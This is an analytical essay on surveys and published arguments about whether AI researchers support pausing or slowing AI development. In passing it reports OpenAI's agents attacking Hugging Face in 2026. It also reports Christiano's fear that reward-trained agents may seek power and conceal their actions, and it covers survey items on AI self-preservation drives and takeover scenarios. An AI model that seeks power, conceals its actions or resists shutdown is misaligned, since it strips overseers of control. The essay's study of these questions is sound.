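The Cybernews result is the only one in the table with a majority for slowing or pausing AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers favoured "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". The total is correct, since 39.2% favoured slowing and 15.7% favoured a temporary suspension, but "stopping" is misleading because the suspension would be temporary. Without the 15.7%, the share is close to the AI Impacts figures, though some of that group would no doubt have chosen a slowdown if Cybernews had not offered a pause.

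The poll is very small. Its percentages are consistent with 102 answers to this question: 40 people for slowing down, 16 for a pause, 26 for the current pace and 20 whose answers the press accounts don't describe. Even if Cybernews had chosen these people at random, the margin of error on the 54.9% who favored slowing down or pausing would be almost 10 points, giving a range of roughly 45% to 65%. The poll therefore cannot establish that a majority of AI researchers held that view.

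There is also no sign that the sample was random. Cybernews ran the poll online from 1 to 9 October 2026 and accepted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning. This included preprints, which don't require peer review, so a student with one preprint would qualify. Playtech reports the respondents' regions (43.7% Europe, 26.2% Asia, 21.4% North America) but not how Cybernews found them or how many people declined. If the invitation mentioned the dangers of AI, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Playtech also warns that the results don't represent a consensus of the scientific community.

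The respondents' other answers are mixed evidence on whether they were unusually worried. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave a probability of at least 10% to an AI catastrophe this century. That share is no higher than in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, where 51% gave at least 10% to an even worse outcome, extinction or permanent disempowerment. But Playtech reports that 29.1% expected AI to have a negative effect on humanity in the long run, far more than the 9% of UCL respondents who thought that risks outnumbered benefits, although the two questions differ.

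#### After the summer of 2026

The poll's timing matters just as much, because it came less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman told a podcast that this was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally" (The Straits Times, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*). OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alliancy also mentions that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

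These events could have changed the answers in more than one way. Researchers may have learned something about how hard such systems are to contain, in which case their greater caution was a reasonable response to evidence. They may also have answered out of temporary alarm. And a pause probably sounded less radical once a leading company had carried one out. It's impossible to tell these explanations apart from a single poll, and Cybernews had no earlier round to compare with.

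The Cybernews poll might understate support for a coordinated slowdown because, unlike AI Impacts, Cybernews does not seem to have told respondents to assume that every project would slow equally. Axios reported in September that the Trump administration rejected a pause because it expected China to continue. A respondent who expected the same could have chosen the current pace in the poll and still supported a pause that China joined.

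The respondents also seem to have wanted less speed for different reasons. Slowing down or pausing was favoured by 54.9%, but only 20.4% chose misalignment as the greatest risk, so at least 34.5% favoured slowing down or pausing without putting misalignment first. Many of them presumably had cyberattacks, biological weapons or concentrated power in mind. A slowdown might help with all of these, so the poll is compatible with an incompletely theorized agreement among the people who wanted one. But people who fear cyberattacks might be satisfied once defences improve, while people who fear losing control of AI systems would want to wait until researchers can show that such systems are controllable.

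## Surveys and interviews of AI safety researchers

The large surveys cover people who publish machine learning research, only a small share of whom work on safety. Evidence about safety researchers comes from much smaller samples, which the organizers recruited mainly through fellowships, online forums and their own contacts. One person's answer can visibly change some of the averages, so the number of respondents behind each figure matters.

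### When to build AGI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety researchers with academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part (about 10%). Participants needed only a year of professional experience in machine learning or graduate coursework in it, so some were at the start of their careers.

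Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when we should build it. Respondents had four options:

- never
- eventually, but not soon
- soon, but not as fast as possible
- as fast as possible

Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and about 36% of them preferred rapid development.

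Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can answer "not soon" without wanting AI development to slow down. The safety researchers probably did want a slowdown, because they tended to reject the idea that AGI is too far away to worry about, but Field didn't ask what they would give up to get one.

Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for seven of them.

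| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
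| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and none thought safety work wastes time. People in industry rejected that view most firmly. The groups differed much more on how serious the danger is and whether people could stop a system that misbehaved.

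The first column represents very few people. Field's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 respondents, including 8 safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages all match multiples of one-seventh (11/7 rounds to 1.57 and 33/7 to 4.71), so they probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded Field's study.

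If the seven were a random sample and their answers varied as much as everyone's, chance would typically shift their average on overstated risk by about 0.45 points (the standard deviation of 1.19 divided by √7). Their average differs from the academics' by 1.70 points, almost four times as much, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in who answered. But we can't infer from this calculation whether fellows in Cambridge think like safety researchers elsewhere.

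### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field looked for beliefs that tended to occur together and found two clusters. People with the first view, "AI as a controllable tool", expect future systems to have no goals of their own, trust that people can turn them off, and think catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the second view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool generally wanted AGI sooner.

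The statement about turning AIs off seems most relevant to precaution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated it 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8. Someone who believes AIs can be turned off doesn't expect a mistake with AI to be irreversible, so they have little reason to wait. People in the two clusters could therefore share a precautionary principle and disagree only about whether it applies to AI.

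Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements, which belong to different clusters.

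Field suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

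Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents' beliefs barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. The result doesn't support the idea that exposure to the arguments makes people worry, though reading for a few minutes is very different from knowing the subject well.

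### Pausing when a model proves dangerous

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked about the third level of commitment, a conditional pause, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 experts to judge 50 practices for laboratories trying to build AGI, and 51 of them replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at such laboratories, and most of the others worked in academia, nonprofits or think tanks. Stuart Russell and several safety researchers at Google DeepMind took part, and many of the other respondents specialized in governance.

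One statement read: "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." The average answer was 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). This implies that at least about 78% of those with an opinion agreed. If fewer had, the average would have been below 1.55, too low to round to 1.6, even if everyone who agreed had done so strongly.

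Laboratory staff rated the statement 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it contrasts with their ratings of the 50 practices as a whole, which were more favourable than those of academics and civil society. By the same reasoning as before, at least two-thirds of laboratory staff agreed that laboratories should pause.

The word "sufficiently" makes the statement hard to reject. To disagree, a respondent would almost have to say that a laboratory should keep developing a model it knows to be too dangerous. Schuett and colleagues didn't specify a threshold, so people who agreed could have had very different ones in mind. They also didn't ask respondents for their reasons. They suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement, and noted that some respondents may have been thinking of the present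 and others of a time much closer to AGI.

The rest of the list helps to show what kind of caution these experts preferred. 98% agreed with each of the five practices that scored highest:

- assessing risks before deployment
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning audits by third parties
- restricting how people can use powerful models
- hiring outside teams to attack models and expose their weaknesses

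The least popular practice was notifying other laboratories before deploying a powerful model (0.4). A rule against deploying models much more capable than any existing ones scored second lowest (0.6), and 16.2% opposed it, the highest share for any practice. Limiting the largest training runs to gradual increases in computing power scored 1.2. Respondents therefore gave less support to restraint that would apply to every model than to a pause after a laboratory has found a danger.

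Self-interest doesn't easily explain the opposition to the rule against large jumps in capability. Laboratory staff were slightly more favourable to the rule (0.9) than other respondents (0.4), although this difference could be due to chance. An outsider might oppose the rule for a practical reason, for example because a laboratory could still use a very capable model internally without the public knowing.

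Schuett and colleagues also invited suggestions. One respondent wanted laboratories to keep a workable way to abandon AGI in case nobody could build it safely, and another wanted them to be prepared to stop any training run that looked risky. Participants at a workshop held during the survey discussed obstacles to good practice, including that laboratories might give up profits for safety only if their rivals did too.

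### Pausing or slowing down now

The most direct evidence on the fourth level comes from the company AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that more than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". By comparison, about 35% of the machine learning authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were most optimistic about slower progress. The questions differ, but AE Studio's was more demanding because it asked for support and specified a dramatic change.

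The statement combines two policies, so the responses don't show how many respondents wanted a complete halt. In an online reply to this criticism, Berg accepted that the wording was too vague for that purpose. The aim had been to find out whether alignment researchers considered the current speed of progress acceptable. The statement also doesn't specify who would slow down or for how long, and a researcher who supports an international agreement might well oppose a halt by one company.

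AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of AI for many years. It gave AI safety organizations $40 for each eligible respondent. AI Safety Camp, a training programme that needed money at the time, received $1,480 of the $3,720 total, so some people may have taken part to help fund it. Berg replied that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the programme, and that about 80% of the sample were receiving funding for their work. Support for a pause or slowdown was lower among respondents who had published a paper, but still above half.

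Berg and colleagues also asked about caution in the respondents' own work. Alignment research can make AI more capable as well as safer, for instance by making a system better at following instructions. Respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that has some chance of advancing capabilities. Many must therefore have wanted the industry to stop or slow down while they continued work that might speed it up.

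This isn't necessarily inconsistent. Berg and colleagues interpreted it to mean that companies are advancing so quickly that alignment research adds very little to their speed. If so, giving up that research would lose its benefits without gaining much time. But respondents clearly weren't following a strict rule against any action that might increase the danger. They seem to have weighed drawbacks against benefits, much as opponents of a pause say they do.

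### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about strategy

Interviews let people explain their views, which rating scales do not. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research group FAR.AI. They included David Krueger, who had signed the 2023 Statement, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the interviews may exaggerate how divided the field is. His counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

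All 17 at least partly accepted that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but they feared different ones. Seven found it plausible that an AI system with the wrong goals would take control of the world, while two rejected this scenario. Gillian Hadfield worried that untrustworthy AI systems would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that society might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running the economy while people lived in something like a wildlife preserve. These outcomes would all be very hard or impossible to reverse, and only some involve extinction.

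Opinions on what to do varied more. Eight people emphasized technical solutions. Seven wanted regulation, but two others were not enthusiastic about it. Three favoured slowing AI development in some way, and one opposed this. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, three people said campaigning for a pause was bad, while one supported a pause.

These small counts leave out differences between the researchers' views. Alex Turner would have preferred slower progress but disagreed with proposals for a pause, because he considered the technical fears behind them baseless. Ben Cottier wanted more time because he doubted that researchers would quickly find a good way to align AI. Both liked the idea of slower progress, but only Cottier's reason would justify making sacrifices for it.

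Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, gave the clearest precautionary argument. She would assume that AI could cause serious problems unless she knew that it could not, and she considered that possibility unacceptable. Like the Wingspread text, her argument puts the burden of proof on developers. Jamie Bernardi also thought people should be cautious with AI because it could destabilize the world, even if nobody could say in advance how a catastrophe would happen.

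Nora Belrose also feared an irreversible outcome but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, and the chance that extreme inequality would become permanent at around 5%. She wanted to accelerate open-source AI so that a small elite could not control the technology, though she accepted that this would make misuse easier. Elmore and Belrose shared the general aim of preventing a permanent loss, but their reasons favoured different actions.

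McLean approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but nobody was available to take part. Given MIRI's pessimism, its researchers would probably have added to the number who wanted to slow or stop development.

#### Why risk estimates are hard to compare

Individual risk estimates vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Belrose puts it at a few per cent. Even people who give the same estimate may disagree about what would reduce the risk.

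In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked one question about the risk from doing too little technical safety research and another about the risk from misaligned AI more generally. He thought some people might give a lower answer to the first question because they expected significant danger to remain even after an enormous research effort. Those people have a strong reason to want more than research funding, since they think research alone would leave much of the risk in place.

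Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, two groups likely to contain many worried researchers. A commenter on a copy of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered why other estimates were lower. The commenter suggested that chance or respondents' knowledge that the survey came from Bensinger might have played a part. Estimates that people publish under their own names might also tend to be lower.

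### How far up the levels agreement reaches

Safety researchers clearly share the first two levels of commitment. Almost all of them support more research. In *Expert Survey*, 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one technical area as both important and tractable. But the organizers had mainly invited people who had written key papers in those areas, and had encouraged them to rate only subjects they knew. The respondents were therefore largely judging the value of their own specialities, and they were asked whether an extra $10 million would bring progress.

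The same survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. Society could recover from harm of that size, so respondents' answers need not reflect any special concern about irreversible outcomes.

Schuett and colleagues found strong support in principle for pausing development. Once someone proposes a specific threshold for pausing, that support could lead to a practical agreement or only to the minimum that everyone accepts.

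Most people who answer surveys on LessWrong probably support the fourth level. The few safety researchers in Field's study lean the same way. The interviews show that a respected minority disagrees, but there were too few interviews to estimate its size. None of these studies included a question about the fifth level, prohibition until safety is shown. Field's "never" is stricter, because that prohibition would end once developers had met its conditions.

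### Worry as a reason for joining the field

People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to spend their careers making it safe. Widespread concern among safety researchers is therefore partly a selection effect, and treating it as independent evidence of danger would be circular.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new machine learning graduates are very worried about an AI catastrophe. If 10% of the worried graduates and 0.5% of the others go into safety research, the field gains 10 worried people and, on average, 4.5 others. About 69% of the newcomers are very worried, compared with 10% of all graduates, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

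Hiring and funding could strengthen the effect. Richard Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, thought the field tried too hard to gain power, for example by favouring people concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants. Four interviewees also complained that many people in the field adopt the opinions of a few leading thinkers. If they are right, a hundred worried researchers may have formed far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

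Some of the precautionary attitude in these surveys could also reflect researchers' temperament rather than conclusions they reached about AI. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions such as anxiety. Fewer than 15% showed a strong inclination to take risks. When choosing between money now and more money later, over 70% discounted the future very little. Berg and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion and aversion to risk might help draw people to AI safety.

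But caution as a trait probably isn't the whole explanation. Among the personality traits and moral values that Berg and colleagues examined, how much respondents valued liberty best predicted their views on pausing or slowing AI. This suggests a political disagreement about restricting what people may do, in addition to any difference in how much respondents fear a catastrophe.

Self-selection also explains some results better than others. Near-universal agreement at the first two levels is unsurprising, because a person needs some concern about AI and some faith in research to want a job in safety research. Nobody has to support a pause to get such a job, and supporting one might even be awkward at a leading laboratory. Majority support for pausing or slowing down is therefore somewhat more informative than majority concern, although the people who worry most are probably also the most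 willing to support it.

This doesn't mean that safety researchers are wrong. People who worry about earthquakes may be more likely to become seismologists, but they still know more about earthquakes than most people do. Many machine learning authors presumably chose their field because they found AI exciting or expected it to do a lot of good. Self-selection may therefore explain their greater optimism as much as it explains safety researchers' concern.

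## Researchers who oppose pauses, and their reasons

Surveys can measure how many researchers don't want AI development to slow down, but they rarely cover the reasons. Some opponents have explained their reasons in public, and only some of those reasons count against a shared precautionary attitude. A researcher might oppose a pause because they think the danger is imaginary, because they think a pause would make a real danger worse, because they want to pause later, or because they would rather strengthen society's defences. The people discussed below are prominent writers, not a representative sample, so their views can't show how common each reason is.

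### Doubting the danger

Two early critics of the March 2023 pause letter were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. In an online conversation they agreed that a pause was "premature", according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). Ng then summarized their case in a newsletter, *Time to push back on AI pessimism* (2023). It amounts to this argument:

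1. The letter's claims about the harm AI could do are sensationalistic and unrealistic.
2. AGI is decades away, so a six-month pause would do little good.
3. A pause would slow down valuable innovations.
4. It would not work unless governments intervened, which would do even more damage to competition and innovation.
5. A pause would therefore do more harm than good.

The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise. If half a year is too short to matter over decades, it is also too short to delay the benefits by much. The third and fourth premises describe drawbacks that somebody who feared extinction might well accept. Ng felt strongly about the fourth, and Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quoted him as calling the proposal "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce it.

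*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* gives some of the reasoning behind the first premise. LeCun did not expect large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to develop into AGI. Another argument in the conversation was that people smart enough to build superintelligent systems would very probably be smart enough to give them good objectives. A reader of the transcript replied that enough optimization towards any goal, "no matter how noble", is dangerous even without robots or weapons. This resembles instrumental convergence, discussed in the previous section.

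The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made it harder to call loss of control unrealistic, although nobody permanently lost control of anything. LeCun, however, considers language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. He explained why to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, and was still saying so in September 2026. If he is right, we can learn little from the misbehaviour of today's agents about the systems that might one day be powerful enough to take over.

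LeCun and Ng's opposition is therefore poor evidence about their principles. Gardiner's version of precaution applies only to realistic outcomes, and they don't think this one is realistic. But Ng also called loss of control "unlikely", which is a weaker claim. An outcome with a 2% chance is unlikely, but a cautious person would still want to guard against it if it were permanent. Neither man's summary gives a probability, so it is hard to tell whether they reject the danger outright or think it too small to justify a pause.

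### Expecting a pause to make things worse

Nora Belrose led research on the inner workings of AI models at the research group EleutherAI. She argued against pausing AI in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose 2023), her contribution to a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She distinguished the pause that advocates would ideally impose from the one that governments would probably adopt, and gave three main reasons to expect the second kind to increase the risk.

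#### Lost feedback

Her argument about research runs as follows:

1. Nobody gets a complex system exactly right at the first attempt, so researchers have to test AI systems, notice faults and correct them.
2. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well.
3. A pause would therefore make alignment research worse.

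Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and relied mostly on theory. In her view, their work achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas.

Commenters on *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that a pause would stop capabilities progress too, so alignment research would not fall further behind. One thought GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of empirical work. Another said governments could use the time to develop standards and regulations even if alignment research stalled. Belrose answered that she expected alignment research of considerably lower quality, not literally a return to pure theory. A commenter who had studied the game-playing system AlphaZero gave her some support, valuing one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018.

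Even if Belrose is right about all this, it follows only that researchers learn less in a year of pause than in a year with newer models. That lowers the option value of a pause, but she needs her other arguments to show that a pause is dangerous.

#### Stored-up computing power

Belrose opposes a pause because she thinks it would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump in AI capability. She assumed that a pause would stop companies from training larger models but would not stop chips from improving, because chips have so many other uses. At the rate she cited, the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years. Companies could use all of this increase, known as a hardware overhang, as soon as the pause ended. Belrose thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in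 capability, because they leave people too little time to find and correct mistakes.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. At the same rate, six months of better chips would add only about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Companies could also buy more chips during the pause, but the argument is still much weaker against the six-month pause in the 2023 letter than against a ten-year pause.

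One commenter accepted that a badly placed limit on training computation would backfire and concluded that pauses should have a "high ceiling". If dangerously powerful AI would first appear after a training run of 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a limit of 10²³ would be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake those that paused. A limit of 10²⁸ would still allow models trained with 500 times as much computation as GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so researchers would have newer systems to study. It would also delay the most dangerous systems until developers found more efficient methods. The commenter admitted that nobody knows where the danger begins, and suggested a limit that starts near the current level and doubles every year.

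This reply answers two of Belrose's arguments, but it gives up the immediate halt that the letter requested. It also depends on regulators guessing the dangerous level well enough not to set the limit above it.

#### Less careful developers

Belrose's third argument is that if only Western countries paused, the most advanced AI would come from less careful developers. She considered an international pause highly unlikely, because each country could gain an economic and military advantage by refusing to join or by cheating. Under a Western pause, she argued, the researchers least concerned about safety would move to laboratories elsewhere, other governments would invest heavily to catch up, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad.

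Belrose would oppose a pause even if other countries joined it. She thinks enforcing a global pause would require institutions so powerful that they would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so she is weighing one irreversible outcome against another.

A commenter replied that international inspectors already check nuclear facilities, under a system set up during the Cold War, when tensions were much greater. Another expected governments to claim compliance while secretly cheating. The nuclear example weakens the argument about tyranny, because inspections have not required a world government. It is less reassuring about cheating, because copying software is far easier than hiding a uranium enrichment plant.

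#### Who has to prove what

Belrose began her essay with an assumption she hoped readers would accept, that the burden of proof falls on people who want to pause AI because governments don't pause most new technologies. Holly Elmore, the pause campaigner whom McLean interviewed, replied: "You could have stopped here. This is our crux." Another commenter showed that the burden of proof depends on what AI is compared with. It would fall on developers if AI is compared with a more intelligent life form, since people don't usually bring those to live among them, but on campaigners if AI is compared with other computer programs, since governments don't usually pause the writing of those.

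A reader of *AI pause will likely backfire (Guest Post)*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, objected that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI's risk is at all significant can't treat it like other technologies. The objection is a reason against treating AI as an ordinary technology by default, but it doesn't show that a pause would help. Someone could put the whole burden of proof on developers and still believe Belrose's predictions about chips and rivals.

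In another comment, somebody wrote that Belrose's scepticism about pausing had a "missing mood", because she didn't seem torn about it and hadn't looked for other ways to buy time. A different commenter defended her, saying she had no reason to feel torn because she expected AI to be safe by default and a pause to put that at risk. Belrose then wrote that regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities "sounds good to me". Such regulation could amount to a conditional pause, depending on what happens when a model fails the tests. She also favoured a proposal for legal liability aimed at sudden AI takeoffs, and called slowing AI in general more reasonable than a moratorium.

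### Pausing when a trigger is met

Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky hardly oppose pausing. In October 2023 both defended responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance what protective measures particular dangerous capabilities would require, and promises to pause if it can't put those measures in place.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano made an argument with roughly these steps:

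1. AI developers are not prepared to work with very powerful systems.
2. A lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further than company policies could, and in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately.
3. The world is not united behind that goal, and a pause on large training runs in the West alone could speed up later progress or drive development to places with laxer rules.
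4. The current risk is low enough that continuing is "defensible" for a company or country with a good enough plan for detecting and responding to greater danger.
5. Developers should therefore commit themselves to specific conditions for pausing, and governments should regulate them as well.

The third step uses the same mechanisms that Belrose's essay describes, but Christiano concluded only that the effects of a Western pause were ambiguous. He also thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already have policies that would often lead to temporary pauses or slowdowns.

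His triggers were more precise than anything in the open letters. He praised Anthropic's policy for naming test results that would require stricter protection, and put the chance at "well over 90%" that this threshold would take effect before an irreversible catastrophe. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method said it erred on the side of caution, because a model would count as passing a dangerous task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time, and testers would spend about $1,000 on computing for each task.

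The same commenter disagreed with the fourth step, arguing that continuing might be defensible for an individual company but was not sensible for the world as a whole. The commenter saw perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that better software and more training could overcome the main limitations of existing models, and would not have scaled up the current systems even at those odds. The two agreed on a conditional policy but not on how much risk would be acceptable in an ideal world.

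Christiano also claimed that very good policies of this kind could cut the risk about tenfold, which another commenter called "wild". The commenter expected such policies to produce a pause of a few years at most, and estimated that even a strong international treaty would only reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that his figure assumed international regulation, and that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He worried mainly about whether developers would adopt and carry out good policies. Even a tenfold reduction might not be enough for him, since he thought people could reasonably complain about private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction.

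#### Karnofsky's "partial pause"

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately and resume only in small steps, a process that could take decades. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, which contradicts Belrose's claim that they needed more powerful ones.

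He hesitated because campaigners might get only a "partial pause". He thought it would probably be good if a US law, even without international enforcement at first, banned training runs above the current level until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He would oppose a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to overturn and that did nothing about chips. His support therefore depended on how governments implemented a pause, which a survey question about "a pause" would not capture.

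Conditional pauses appealed to him as a compromise. People who thought the danger was far off and people who wanted to stop today could both agree to stop if particular warning signs appeared. If the signs were specific enough, this would be an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that the two groups would agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A commenter wondered whether this had led him to prefer company policies to an immediate pause. It may have, but his statement that the world should ideally pause is more credible because a pause would probably cost his family money.

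A conditional pause fails if nobody acts when the condition is met. A company that reaches its own threshold will face the same rivals as before and may be tempted to reinterpret the threshold or decide that its protective measures are good enough. A reader of Christiano's post also feared that the public would take "responsible scaling" to mean that pushing ahead was as safe as possible. Christiano accepted that the name could give a false sense of security, and he and Karnofsky insisted that company policies were no substitute for regulation.

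#### Christiano in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

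He thought automated AI research could arrive within several months to several years. If AI systems did all the research, they might make more algorithmic progress in six months than people had made in almost a decade. Developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and conceal what they had done. Recent incidents suggested to him that this could happen in practice. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

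Christiano estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that he had no model behind such precise numbers. Taken literally, they imply that if the first year passes safely, the risk over the next two is about 11.5% (11 ÷ 96), or roughly 6% a year. He therefore expected the risk to grow, which is a reason to prepare quickly.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, found the statement notable because Christiano had long been associated with more gradual and hopeful predictions. But Christiano's 2023 position already included readiness to pause, and the main change is how soon he expects the danger. In 2023 he considered the risk at the time low enough for development to continue under a good plan, but in 2026 he did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

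He did not call for a pause, though his earlier reasoning seems to support one in this case, at least until protective measures improve. He wanted domestic and international coordination, and said developers could reduce the risk themselves by "slowing development as necessary", but did not specify when slowing would be necessary.

His new position may partly explain the omission. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he said only that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem", which is far milder than his personal statement. One commenter on that statement thought a director would naturally soften his public writing, and a critic expected him to stop discussing AI companies candidly. He may also still think that a pause by one company or country would do little good. His case shows that a person can strongly believe in conditional pauses and still leave it unclear whether the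 condition has been met.

### Strengthening society instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose broad restrictions for another reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades because organizations adopt new technology slowly. Their argument about policy runs approximately as follows:

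1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI.
2. Policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they would also do damage by reducing competition and making society depend on a few providers.
3. Measures that help society withstand and recover from harm are useful whether or not the more alarming predictions come true.
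4. Governments should therefore invest in resilience and avoid drastic restrictions while they try to reduce the uncertainty.

The measures they support include better defences against cyberattacks, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

Resilience is a sensible response to the many harms governments can recover from, but it is much less convincing against an irreversible outcome such as extinction, as David Krueger argued. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI system would have to get through many ordinary defences before it could kill everyone, so stronger defences also make extinction less likely. That answer depends on their prediction that change will be slow. If Christiano is right that AI could achieve a decade of algorithmic progress in half a year, the defences might not improve in time.

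Some ways of building resilience can also be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see openly available models as a way to prevent concentrated power, but nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it. Karnofsky worried that later improvements could make such a model more dangerous than when it first spread.

In 2023, Narayanan and two co-authors endorsed "applying the precautionary principle" in their reply to the Statement on AI Risk. But by 2025, he and Kapoor considered precaution poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. He may have changed his mind, or he may have used "precaution" to mean modest safeguards in 2023 and broad restrictions in 2025.

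### What precaution still excludes

A precautionary attitude requires being willing to give something up now. Even if Belrose could oppose every proposed pause and still call herself cautious, the term would exclude people who consider a permanent catastrophe realistic but would give up nothing to prevent it. Anyone can say that a particular policy would backfire, so it helps to ask opponents what they would accept if their objection no longer applied.

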